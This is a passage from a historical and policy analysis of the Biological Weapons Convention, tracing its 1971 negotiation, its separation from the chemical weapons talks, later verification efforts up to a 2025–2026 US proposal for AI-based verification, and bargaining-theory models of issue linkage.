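Secretary of State Rogers wrote to Nixon on 23 April that the Soviet Union had moved from propaganda to serious negotiation. He proposed responding generously and working from the Soviet text. Kissinger (1971) recorded the president's approval and summarised Leonard's instructions in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The State Department, the arms control agency and the Pentagon, including the Joint Chiefs, had agreed on the instructions. Leonard was to seek a withdrawal clause and a preamble stating that the treaty was meant to prevent use. He was also to reject the passages implying that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, though Rogers was not sure whether rejecting them would hold up an agreement.

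Kissinger also explained why the United States had stopped asking for inspection. He argued that inspections could not work unless they were "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and that biological weapons were of doubtful use. Every agency therefore considered complaints to the UN the only system they could get, and "hence adequate for these particular weapons". But the lack of a better procedure does not make this one adequate, so the argument depends on the judgement that a cheat would gain little. Kissinger also gave the same reason Pedersen had in 1969, that a treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted by itself.

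Leitenberg instead writes that the American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification from the British draft. But Kissinger told Nixon in his memorandum that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for it, which agrees with what Porter had told the committee in 1969. Britain's plan for the Secretary-General to investigate reported attacks did disappear from the draft.

On 5 August, 128 days after the Soviet draft, the two superpowers submitted identical texts. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) prints the version they agreed on. Compared with the Soviet draft, it had changed in several ways:

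- **Possession.** Parties could not "retain" prohibited agents, as well as not make or acquire them. The test of peaceful purpose now used Britain's word, "justification".
- **Transfers.** Parties would not pass weapons or agents to anyone, directly or indirectly.
- **Use.** The preamble expressed the wish to "exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using biological agents and toxins as weapons.
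- **Withdrawal.** A party could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and would have to explain itself to the Security Council.
- **The Geneva Protocol.** The reference to "any chemical and any biological means of warfare" had gone, and so had the description of the Protocol as generally recognised law.

The Americans had got nearly everything in Leonard's instructions. The Soviet Union kept its article on chemical negotiations almost word for word and avoided both a ban on research and any procedure outside the Security Council. The United States did not much want the ban or the procedure either. A research ban would have caused trouble for the American programme, which Nixon's order still allowed to study offensive techniques to plan defences.

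Accounts of the draft differed on how quickly parties would have to destroy their weapons. The official text left the number of months blank, a Reuters report in The Press, *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), gave three, and the copy that Senator Edmund Muskie put into the *Congressional Record* gave two. According to the Reuters report, some delegates considered the draft the committee's first "true" disarmament measure, because governments would have to destroy weapons they possessed. Earlier agreements, such as the seabed treaty, had banned things that nobody had yet done. In *Ban on Biological Weapons* (1971), Muskie welcomed the draft in the Senate the next day, hoped it would be a first step towards eliminating chemical weapons, and drew his colleagues' attention to the article requiring negotiations on them.

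### The autumn revisions

Most committee members had accepted by then that a biological treaty would come first. Without Soviet support for a single treaty, the non-aligned states could not stop the superpowers. Mexico still preferred to cover both weapons together and suggested that states renounce biological weapons unilaterally while negotiations on a joint treaty continued. The others turned to improving the text.

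Eleven of the twelve non-aligned delegations, all but Argentina, submitted a joint list of amendments. They wanted a stronger commitment on chemical weapons, preamble wording that kept chemical and biological weapons linked, and a statement that savings from disarmament should go to development. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's report shows that several smaller changes came from individual delegations. Egypt proposed restoring the British phrase "never in any circumstances" to Article I. Sweden suggested a broader definition of toxins, so the final text covers them "whatever their origin or method of production". The treaty thus included the rule the United States had adopted for itself in February 1970, when it extended its renunciation to synthesised toxins.

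Italy and the Netherlands asked to add the word "protective" to the permitted purposes. Others were understandably nervous, since a government could describe almost any work on dangerous organisms as protective. The United States and the Soviet Union both stated for the record that the word did not create a loophole and meant only that parties could develop devices and methods to protect people against biological agents. The final text left each government to judge which work counted as protective.

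Canada and Morocco wanted parties to notify the treaty's depositaries, the governments holding its official documents, when they had destroyed their weapons. The sponsors did not write this into Article II, although both superpowers called on parties to give such notice. The sponsors also extended the time for destruction to nine months. A duty to report would have taken little effort to meet and would have given other governments a statement to compare with their intelligence. It was a modest form of the openness Britain had suggested in 1968 and dropped in 1969.

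On 28 September the Soviet Union and its six allies on the committee submitted the finished draft together with the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands. Japan and the twelve non-aligned members did not sponsor it, though the non-aligned members had not obstructed the biological treaty. The same day, those twelve presented a joint memorandum on how to ban chemical weapons, stressing the "immense importance and urgency" of doing so.

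### What Britain lost

The British, Soviet and final texts differed most on use, research and investigation. The British column below describes the drafts of 1969.

| Subject | British drafts | Soviet draft, March 1971 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Banned in Article I | No article; the preamble calls use repugnant | No article; the preamble aims to exclude use completely |
| Research | Banned if aimed at making prohibited agents | Not mentioned; development banned | Not mentioned; development banned |
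| Toxins | Not covered in the first draft | Covered | Covered, whatever their origin or method of production |
| Investigating complaints | Secretary-General for attacks, if the victim complains; Security Council for other breaches | Security Council for all breaches | Security Council for all breaches, with consultation also possible through UN procedures |
| Security Council veto | Could block an inquiry into secret production | Could block any inquiry | Could block any inquiry, and the finding needed for assistance |
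| Chemical weapons | Good-faith negotiations on effective measures to strengthen existing limits | Good-faith negotiations on banning development, production and stockpiling | Continued good-faith negotiations towards "early agreement" on a ban |

Britain had seen the ban on use as the way to bind every party equally, whatever its reservations to the Geneva Protocol. The United States answered that a state with no biological weapons could not use them. That is mostly true, but a state could still keep a reservation allowing it to retaliate with biological weapons while promising in another treaty never to possess any. The superpowers tried to address this legal inconsistency by stating how their reservations applied to weapons covered by the new treaty. They and Britain also declared that the treaty would remain in force in wartime. Through these statements and Egypt's phrase in Article I,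 Britain recovered much of what it had wanted. Later conferences of the parties still found it necessary to affirm that use would violate Article I, as Tuzmukhamedov (2021) notes in his introduction to the treaty for the United Nations.

The loss of the research ban was probably more serious. Britain's rule was hard to apply because it depended on the researcher's aim, but it would have given other governments grounds to ask about work that had not yet produced a weapon. The final treaty bans development without saying where research stops and development begins. McRae's line at engineering development would not have helped much, because the parties could not see into one another's laboratories.

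Ten delegations, including Britain, Sweden, Canada, Japan and Egypt, suggested ways to strengthen the compliance procedures. They obtained an addition to Article V, under which parties would consult one another about problems. The addition allowed them to do so through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations, but the negotiators did not specify these procedures. A complaint about a breach would still go to the Security Council, where five countries, including the treaty's three main sponsors, had a veto.

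Other arms control agreements of the period had stronger means of verification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America set up its own agency. The superpowers were planning to use satellites to check limits on their missiles. Satellites were the usual substitute for inspection, but they were of little help with biological weapons because they could not show what a laboratory was growing, as they could show the number of missile silos.

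Britain did recover the clause promising assistance. Zanders recounts that it disappeared from the draft and returned shortly before the negotiators finished. Argentina, Italy, Morocco, Nigeria, the Netherlands and Britain had asked for it. In Article VII, parties undertake to help another party that requests it, if the Security Council decides that a violation has exposed that party to danger. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union said that medical and other humanitarian aid would be appropriate, and Britain added that each country would decide for itself whether it could provide the help requested.

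This was much weaker than what Mulley had described in 1968. He had wanted swift investigation and assistance, rather than inspection, to deter an attack. Under the final text, a permanent member that launched an attack could veto the inquiry and then veto the finding that would bring help to the victim. Other countries could still send doctors and vaccines without the Council's permission, as they could have done without a treaty.

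### Article IX and chemical weapons

The non-aligned states focused on the promise to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which became Article IX. The August draft committed parties to "conduct negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to prohibit these weapons. In the final text, each party affirms "the recognized objective of effective prohibition" and undertakes to continue negotiating in good faith toward early agreement. The final preamble describes the biological treaty as a first possible step, the Soviet delegation's phrase from March. Its opening paragraph mentions both chemical and biological weapons, whereas the August draft mentioned only biological weapons and toxins there.

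Article IX obliges governments to negotiate but not to reach agreement. A party would violate it by refusing to discuss chemical weapons at all, or perhaps by negotiating with no intention of agreeing, but not by rejecting every proposal on the ground that nobody could verify compliance. The eleven delegations had asked for wording that reflected the principle of complete prohibition, but they got "effective" prohibition instead. That word suited governments that wanted inspection, since they could argue that an unverified ban would not be effective.

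No document from the negotiations gives an explicit reason for the lack of a deadline, but several reasons can be inferred. The technical work was still at an early stage. During 1971 the committee received an American paper on sealing former nerve agent plants and taking samples, a Canadian one on detecting chemicals in the atmosphere, an Italian one on how to list the substances to be banned, and two Japanese ones on verification. Leonard had said the previous summer that he did not know what adequate verification would involve. A government in that position could not honestly promise to finish by a certain date. The United States also kept its chemical weapons for deterrence, and according to Danilevich the Soviet Union was determined to match them.

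It is also unclear what should have happened when a deadline passed. If the biological treaty had lapsed, the parties would have lost a useful ban because they had failed to agree on another. If nothing had happened, the deadline would have been little more than a statement of hope. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had faced the same problem over nuclear disarmament and also settled for a promise to negotiate in good faith.

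Mexico suggested a better way to keep up the pressure. It proposed that parties stop developing, producing and stockpiling highly toxic chemical agents for weapons until they agreed on a comprehensive treaty. Armies could have kept their existing stocks, but delay would have become inconvenient as those stocks aged. The United States had already stopped making lethal chemical weapons, so it would have given up little at first. But a moratorium would have been as hard to verify as a permanent ban, and difficulty of verification was the standing American objection. The final treaty does not include a moratorium.

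Article XII remained. It said that the parties would meet five years after the treaty came into force to review how it was working, including the negotiations on chemical weapons. This gave critics a date on which to ask what had been done, but no power to act if nothing had been. The drafting in the autumn had made the commitment clearer and a little more embarrassing to ignore, but it had not given any government that wanted to keep its chemical weapons a new reason to give them up.

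British ministers presented the article as a real commitment. Anthony Kershaw of the Foreign Office told the Commons on 29 November that discussions on chemical weapons had been in progress for some time and would resume in Geneva in the new year (Hansard, 1971).

### The General Assembly vote

The General Assembly commended the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France, which had stayed away from the Geneva committee throughout, abstained. According to Tuzmukhamedov, four more delegations later asked the UN to record them as in favour. The Assembly asked the depositary governments to open the convention for signature as soon as possible.

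The treaty had three depositaries, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, so that a state could sign in the capital of whichever one recognised its government. It would come into force once 22 governments had ratified it, including those three. This condition was easier to meet than the one in the Soviet bloc's earlier draft, which would have let France hold up the treaty. Rogers had predicted in April 1971 that, if all went well, governments could sign early in 1972. They began signing on 10 April 1972, a year and eleven days after the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty.

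## What happened to both treaties after 1972

### Washington's promise to negotiate

The Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft chemical weapons treaty in Geneva at the end of March 1972, two weeks before the biological treaty opened for signature. They modelled the draft on the biological treaty and again left each government to monitor its own compliance. The United States was about to promise, in Article IX of the biological treaty, to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons, but it had no settled negotiating position.

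On 28 July 1972 the White House ordered a "prompt review" of the American position, known as NSSM 157. The review went slowly, according to the summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. In January 1973 Kissinger told officials to look again at verification, including the idea of national committees to supervise compliance. That spring Helmut Sonnenfeldt of his staff suggested chemical weapons as a subject on which Nixon and Brezhnev might agree during Brezhnev's upcoming visit. In November Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of state, sent Kissinger three proposals for limiting chemical weapons, but before the end of the month he recommended doing another study first.

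Rush wanted more time because of binary munitions, a new type of nerve gas weapon that keeps two less toxic chemicals apart until firing. Seymour Weiss, who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau, thought the government should examine whether it needed chemical weapons at all, and binary ones in particular, before asking Nixon to choose a negotiating programme. Nixon then ordered a study of chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. Senior officials were due to discuss it on 27 January 1975, two and a half years after the review began.

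Article IX seems to have obliged the United States to have a position, but not to have influenced which one it chose. Rush apparently referred to the biological treaty in his memorandum, since the editors' note directs readers to the treaty's text. But the officials mostly argued about verification and military need, as they had before the treaty existed. None of this clearly broke the promise in Article IX.

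Japan tried to get around the difficulty as Britain had in 1968, when it proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. In spring 1973 a Japanese diplomat named Nomura told American officials that his government had suggested a "partial approach", banning only the development and production of the most toxic chemicals. He thought this feasible because the Soviet Union was reluctant to allow inspections on its territory. Few governments had responded. Japan tabled a draft treaty in April 1974 that would have let the ban widen in stages, and that July Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to consider a joint initiative on the most dangerous lethal chemicals. The joint initiative never appeared, and in 1976 Britain submitted a fuller draft covering chemical weapons in general.

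### Two treaties in the Senate

American diplomats had separated biological from chemical weapons in the Geneva negotiations, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee linked them again. It had held up the Geneva Protocol since 1971 because it objected to Nixon's exceptions for tear gas and herbicides. When Nixon submitted the biological weapons treaty in August 1972, the committee held that up too until it could settle the dispute over the Protocol.

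The armed services wanted to keep the option of using tear gas. According to the Office of the Historian, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended in 1973 that troops be allowed to use it where it might prevent or delay killing, for example when civilians or American nuclear weapons were in danger.

President Ford's administration found a compromise in December 1974. The United States kept its legal view that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, but as a matter of national policy it gave up the first use of both in war, with one exception for each. It could still use herbicides to clear vegetation in and around its own bases, and tear gas in defensive situations to save lives. The Senate approved both treaties on 16 December. Ford signed the ratifications in January 1975, and the BWC came into force on 26 March, when Britain, the Soviet Union and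 the United States deposited their ratifications.

A dispute over chemicals had delayed the biological treaty in Washington for more than two years. The committee's linkage worked better than the Soviet Union's because the committee was withholding something the administration wanted and asked for a limited concession in return. It also helped that American troops had left Vietnam, so the administration was giving up little it still used.

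### The chemical talks, 1977–1993

The United States and the Soviet Union opened bilateral talks on chemical weapons in 1977. By July 1980 they had agreed that parties should declare their stocks and factories and destroy them within ten years, but they still disagreed about inspection. Relations had worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Reagan's administration did not resume the talks.

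By then the biological treaty was affecting the argument about chemical weapons, though not in the way its negotiators had hoped. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. In March 1980, during the first BWC review conference, the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US officials did not believe them but could not check, and they never took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

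In 1981 the Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading toxins in Southeast Asia, which refugees described as "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists concluded that the yellow spots collected as evidence were bee droppings, and later laboratory tests largely failed to find the toxins. The BWC thus had no reliable way to expose a violation at Sverdlovsk or to clear a government that may have been innocent in Southeast Asia.

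Reagan concluded that a chemical treaty needed much stronger inspection. In January 1984 he reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had violated the BWC. In April Vice President George Bush brought a draft chemical treaty to Geneva. Under the draft, inspectors could reach a suspect site within 24 hours of a request, and the government concerned could not refuse them. The draft applied to sites that governments owned or controlled. Soviet delegates complained that this would open all of their industry, which belonged to the state, but little of America's.

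Some officials in Washington reportedly supported such intrusive terms because they expected the Soviet Union to reject them. The administration wanted Congress to fund binary weapons, and a serious offer to negotiate made that request easier to defend. The draft still made inspection without a right of refusal the American position, which the Soviet Union could later accept.

The Soviet Union agreed to mandatory inspections on request in August 1987, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced the change at the Geneva conference. Mikhail Gorbachev had said in April that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, and in October foreign delegates toured a chemical weapons site at Shikhany. There is little sign that Article IX had any part in this. Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy on inspection in general. He had accepted inspection for conventional forces in 1986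 and was about to accept it for medium-range missiles.

The Americans then became more cautious, as their military and intelligence agencies considered what foreign inspectors might see in the United States. Kissinger had raised the same worry about biological inspections in 1971. In 1991 the United States and several allies proposed letting the inspected country protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the negotiators settled on a similar procedure, called managed access.

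The Iran–Iraq war did more than either superpower's diplomacy to make chemical disarmament urgent. UN experts confirmed in March 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian troops, and Iraq kept using them until the war ended in 1988. Its attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of civilians. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol and call for an early treaty on chemical weapons. Because Iraq had broken the Protocol's ban on use, the Protocol's weakness mattered more here than anything in the BWC.

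The war also revived a British idea from 1969 that the UN Secretary-General should investigate biological attacks. In 1982 the General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to investigate alleged breaches of the Protocol. The UN experts went to Iran on the Secretary-General's authority, which covers both chemical and biological weapons and does not depend on a Security Council vote.

On 1 June 1990 Bush, by now president, and Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002, under inspection. The agreement never came into force, but it showed other governments that the two countries with the largest stocks were prepared to disarm. It is also the best test of whether cheating on the biological treaty damaged the chemical talks. Bush already knew from a defector that the Soviet Union had a large secret biological programme, and in May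 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow had protested privately about it. He still signed the chemical agreement, and the violation strengthened the case for the inspections it included.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Bush dropped two remaining American demands: the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and the right to keep a small stock until every country capable of making them had joined. The Geneva conference finished the text of the CWC in September 1992. The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. It came into force in April 1997.

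The CWC's negotiators recalled Article IX of the BWC in the preamble. They also borrowed the BWC's test of purpose, which was more useful and answered Leonard's 1970 question about industrial chemicals such as chlorine. Their approach to checking compliance was almost the opposite of the BWC's.

| Subject | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by governments | Yearly exchange of information, agreed in 1986 and widely ignored | Compulsory declarations of weapons, factories and some industrial chemicals |
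| Routine inspection | None | Military sites and chemical industry |
| Inspection on suspicion | Security Council inquiry, subject to veto | Any party may demand one; three-quarters of the executive council can stop it |
| Destruction of weapons | Nine months, with no outside check | Ten years, later extended, under inspection |
| Organisation | Small support unit in Geneva, since 2006 | Permanent organisation with inspectors in The Hague |

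By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, inspectors had watched the destruction of all the chemical weapons that parties had declared. Inspection has not stopped all cheating. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent on British soil in 2018 and riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards. But international investigators collected samples in Syria, interviewed witnesses and eventually named those responsible, whereas no such body existed to investigate at Sverdlovsk.

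### The secret Soviet programme

By 1974, before the BWC came into force, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that it presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat worked for the military alongside the defence ministry's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, its deputy director in the late 1980s, estimated that the whole programme then employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Outsiders cannot check his figure exactly, but the programme was the largest biological weapons effort that any country is known to have run.

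Western governments had suspected a violation since Sverdlovsk but badly underestimated the size of the programme. They learned more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. After the American and British governments protested privately, their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them and denied any violation, but the experts left convinced that the programme was real. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme's organisation in detail.

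Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, banned the programme in April 1992 and acknowledged the next month that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson, who had earlier found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible, led a team to the city. In 1994 the team showed that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Russia agreed with Britain and the United States in September 1992 to exchange visits, but these stopped in the mid-1990s, and the visitors never entered the main Russian military laboratories. Nobody outside Russia can be certain how much of the programme ended.

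Many people in the programme thought the United States was cheating too. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found nothing that resembled a weapons programme. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying one existed.

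It is hard to say how much this belief mattered. The FBI's deception may have encouraged it, and it also suited people whose careers and budgets depended on an American threat. But the United States had renounced its weapons without letting any other government check, so a Soviet official acting in good faith had no good evidence to persuade a suspicious colleague. Discussions of verification usually focus on catching cheats, but regular visits to Pine Bluff in the 1970s might have been just as useful for showing that the Americans were not cheating.

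The lack of inspections in the treaty probably doesn't explain all of the Soviet programme. Moscow would not have accepted inspectors in 1972, so insisting on them would have meant no biological treaty, and the Soviet Union could have run the same programme legally. But the lack of inspections did leave other governments less informed, and they relied on a defector to tell them in 1989 about an organisation that had existed for some fifteen years.

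Iraq offers some evidence that inspectors could have uncovered a secret biological programme. The ceasefire terms that the Security Council imposed on Iraq after the Gulf War gave UN inspectors far greater powers than any ordinary treaty would. Even so, Iraq hid its biological programme from them for four years. It admitted to the programme only in 1995, after the inspectors found that its import records did not match its explanations.

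### Trying to add verification

As a first step, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added past weapons programmes and current defensive research. Many governments never sent in a report. The Soviet Union sent reports from 1987 but left out Biopreparat's weapons work.

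At the same 1991 conference, the parties asked a group of government experts whether compliance could be checked scientifically. The study, known as VEREX, assessed 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, from studying published research and satellite pictures to inspecting sites and taking samples. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could make cheating harder and give other governments more confidence, although innocent and hostile work would often look alike. They were more hopeful than Britain had been in 1969, but they did not claim that inspectors could prove a country was complying.

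In 1995 governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol based on this work. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no amendment could save it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that a determined violator could escape detection by leaving secret sites out of its declarations. He also said that visits would put American defensive research and drug companies' trade secrets at risk. Defenders of the draft replied that visits were meant to keep declarations honest, and that some violations would go undetected under any treaty. Other delegations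 had objections too. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment, and industrial countries had already cut back the visits.

Mahley's first objection is serious, but it applies to nearly every system of inspection, including the one in the chemical weapons treaty that the United States had ratified four years earlier. His second is more specific to biology. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on secret American projects, including a CIA test of a copy of a Soviet biological bomb. Officials defended the projects as research into protection. Inspectors would have asked about such projects, and other countries might not have accepted the answers.

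When the parties met at the end of that year, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned until the following November. For two decades afterwards, the parties held yearly meetings on subjects such as laboratory safety and disease surveillance, but did not negotiate on verification.

### The working group and the AI proposal

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its decisions.

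According to CBW Events, by August 2025 most delegations had some common ground on starting verification with government reports on laboratories and factories, which an international body would assess. They agreed much less on what the body should do next. A few delegations wanted to start from VEREX and the abandoned protocol, while others preferred to start afresh. Many supported a further group to study verification for 20 days a year, at an estimated cost of $600,000, about 30 per cent of the treaty's annual budget.

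In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work. AI might help analysts find discrepancies between government reports and trade records, scientific papers or satellite images, but someone would still need the right to question governments about them and eventually to enter buildings.

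Specialists disagreed about how seriously to take the offer. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged parties to stop analysing its details and use the unexpected political opening. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London was more guarded. In a *Statement on Biological Weapons* (October 2025), she treated AI-based approaches as an opportunity to modernise the treaty, provided that governments used them to build confidence and cooperation. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* doubted that there was much of a proposal, having expected a working paper or an official explanation and seen neither.

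The American delegation finally discussed the idea in Geneva on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event with Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could strengthen implementation, verification and enforcement, and its first listed question was "What exactly is AI?" CBW Events thought DiNanno's presence showed high-level interest but reported that many aspects of the plan remained unresolved. In the formal talks, CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) describes how the working group had just ended its seventh session without a final report. The yearly meeting that followed lasted a single day because Russia blocked its agenda.

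The AI proposal does not appear in CBW Events' detailed accounts of the group's two sessions in 2026. The United States may still be working on it elsewhere, but it does not seem to have become part of the negotiations. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the American delegation did take a position on ordinary verification in February. It wanted the proposed study group to look only at Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted verification to cover the treaty's promise of peaceful scientific cooperation as well. Delegates were also split over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding.

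The latest session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, adopted only a procedural report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates refusing in the formal meeting to confirm wording they had accepted in private talks, which openly frustrated the chairman. Later in the week, working in small groups, they settled most of the list of subjects that future verification talks might cover. By the end they had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, but none of it binds anyone until they agree on the rest.

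Some of the remaining disputes are about money and procedure, but the most stubborn is about trade. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. The same argument complicated the protocol talks in the 1990s. Most delegations broadly support the draft, and CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two that have objected in recent sessions.

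The group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. If the group succeeds, the conference will set up the new group to study verification, along with bodies for scientific advice and cooperation. In August 2025, CBW Events hoped that real negotiations might follow the review conference after that, due in 2032, sixty years after the treaty opened for signature.

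Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates on his last working day in Geneva that he was still optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates had begun to wonder privately whether another forum might do better. CBW Events suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the obvious choice, which already covers investigations of alleged use.

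## Whether taking the easier issue first speeds overall progress

Critics of separation were right that a chemical ban would take a long time, but it would also have taken a long time without separation if it was hard to agree on. Separation could have brought the biological ban sooner, made it weaker, or delayed the chemical ban. Any of these effects could have occurred without the others, and each depends on what governments would have done if they had kept the two weapons together.

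### Dividing disputes and joining them

In his 1964 essay "Fractionating Conflict", Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who later co-wrote *Getting to Yes*, argued that governments can choose how large to make a dispute, and that they often do better to break it into pieces they can settle one at a time. Britain's 1968 plan followed much the same logic. Busch and Horstmann (1999) point out in *The Game of Negotiations* that experienced negotiators disagree about which issues to take first. Some start with the easy ones to build trust and momentum, while others start with the hard ones because they see no point in settling the easy issues if the hard ones are going to fail.

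Economists have argued for linking issues in negotiations. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known linkages of their day looked like attempts by a country to use its bargaining power on one issue to gain on another. They added that linkage could also benefit everyone. If two countries have different priorities, each can give way on the issue it cares less about, and they can complete agreements that one of them would have refused separately. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining and Linked Agendas*, Horstmann, Markusen and Robles call a similar idea "comparative interest", by analogy with comparative advantage in trade.

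Adding an issue can also prevent a deal. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied the "zone of possible agreement", the terms that every party prefers to no agreement. An extra issue may create or widen this zone, but it may also shrink or remove it. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that early writers on linking issues stressed how much work it adds to negotiations.

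So under the theory, whether Britain or its critics were right depends on how much each side stood to gain or lose from each ban.

### An example with two blocs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a biological ban is worth +4 each to the West and the East, compared with having no treaty. A chemical ban is worth +4 to the East and −2 to the West, which would rather keep its gas. If the two blocs consider both bans as a package, the West gains 2 and the East gains 8, so both accept. If they consider the bans separately, both accept the biological ban, but the West then refuses the chemical ban it would have accepted in the package.

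Now suppose the West would lose 6 from the chemical ban instead of 2, perhaps because it cannot check whether the East has destroyed its stocks. The package would leave the West 2 worse off than no treaty, so the West would refuse it and neither side would gain anything, while separate negotiations would still produce the biological ban.

Even in the first case, the package depends on a threat. The West values the biological ban alone at 4 and both bans together at 2, so the East has to convince the West that it will refuse a separate biological ban, even though the East would also lose 4 by refusing. If the West doubts that the East will keep refusing, it can wait. The Soviet Union held out for about eighteen months after submitting its draft for a single treaty, then agreed to a separate biological ban.

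Nixon's renunciation changed the figures before the serious bargaining began. Suppose 3 of the West's 4 points came from things it could get without a treaty, such as saving money, winning approval and ending the risk of accidents, and only 1 came from binding other countries. Once the West has renounced its biological weapons, it keeps the 3 points with or without a treaty, so a treaty adds just 1. The East's gain from a treaty also falls, say to 2, because it already has the benefit of American disarmament.

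| Case | West's gain from biological treaty | West's loss from chemical ban | Result of a package | Result of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild objection to a chemical ban | 4 | 2 | Both bans: West +2, East +8 | Biological ban only: West +4, East +4 |
| Strong objection | 4 | 6 | No treaty | Biological ban only: West +4, East +4 |
| Mild objection, after renunciation | 1 | 2 | No treaty | Biological ban only: West +1, East +2 |

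After the renunciation, the package fails even though the West objects only mildly to a chemical ban, because the East is offering in exchange something the West has mostly obtained already.

A different division of the 4 points would change this result. If the United States had valued its biological weapons highly, it would already have accepted the loss of giving them up by 1971, and a treaty binding others would have looked more attractive than before. Most officials in 1969 thought the weapons had little use, so the version in the table is closer to what they believed. The East's +4 for a chemical ban may also be too high. Soviet generals were determined not to fall behind the Americans in chemical weapons, and if their government did not really want a ban, there was no combined deal for separation to prevent.

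Giving each bloc a single set of preferences is also a simplification, because the Joint Chiefs, Laird and the arms control agency would each have put different numbers in the table. Roger Fisher had a similar reservation about game theory in general. According to *Getting to Peace* (Mamo, 2016), Fisher worked with game theorists and defended parts of their method as a guide to what people should do, but rejected it as a description of what they actually do.

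### What bargaining models say about order

Busch and Horstmann asked which issue negotiators would choose to settle first. In their model, a buyer and a seller take turns making offers on two goods. Both know that the first good is worth 1 to the buyer, but only the buyer knows whether the second is worth more or less than 1. The second good is the hard issue because this uncertainty can prolong the bargaining.

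In Busch and Horstmann's model, a buyer who puts a low value on the second good wants to prove it so that the seller will lower the price. He can do this by making a generous offer for the first good alone and leaving the second for later. A buyer who valued the second good highly would lose more by waiting, so he would not copy the tactic. If each good changes hands as soon as the parties agree on its price, the tactic works only when they settle the easy issue first. If nothing changes hands until they have settled both, difficulty doesn't affect the order, and they settle the larger issue first if the order matters at all. Everyone in the model prefers to carry out each agreement as soon as it is reached.

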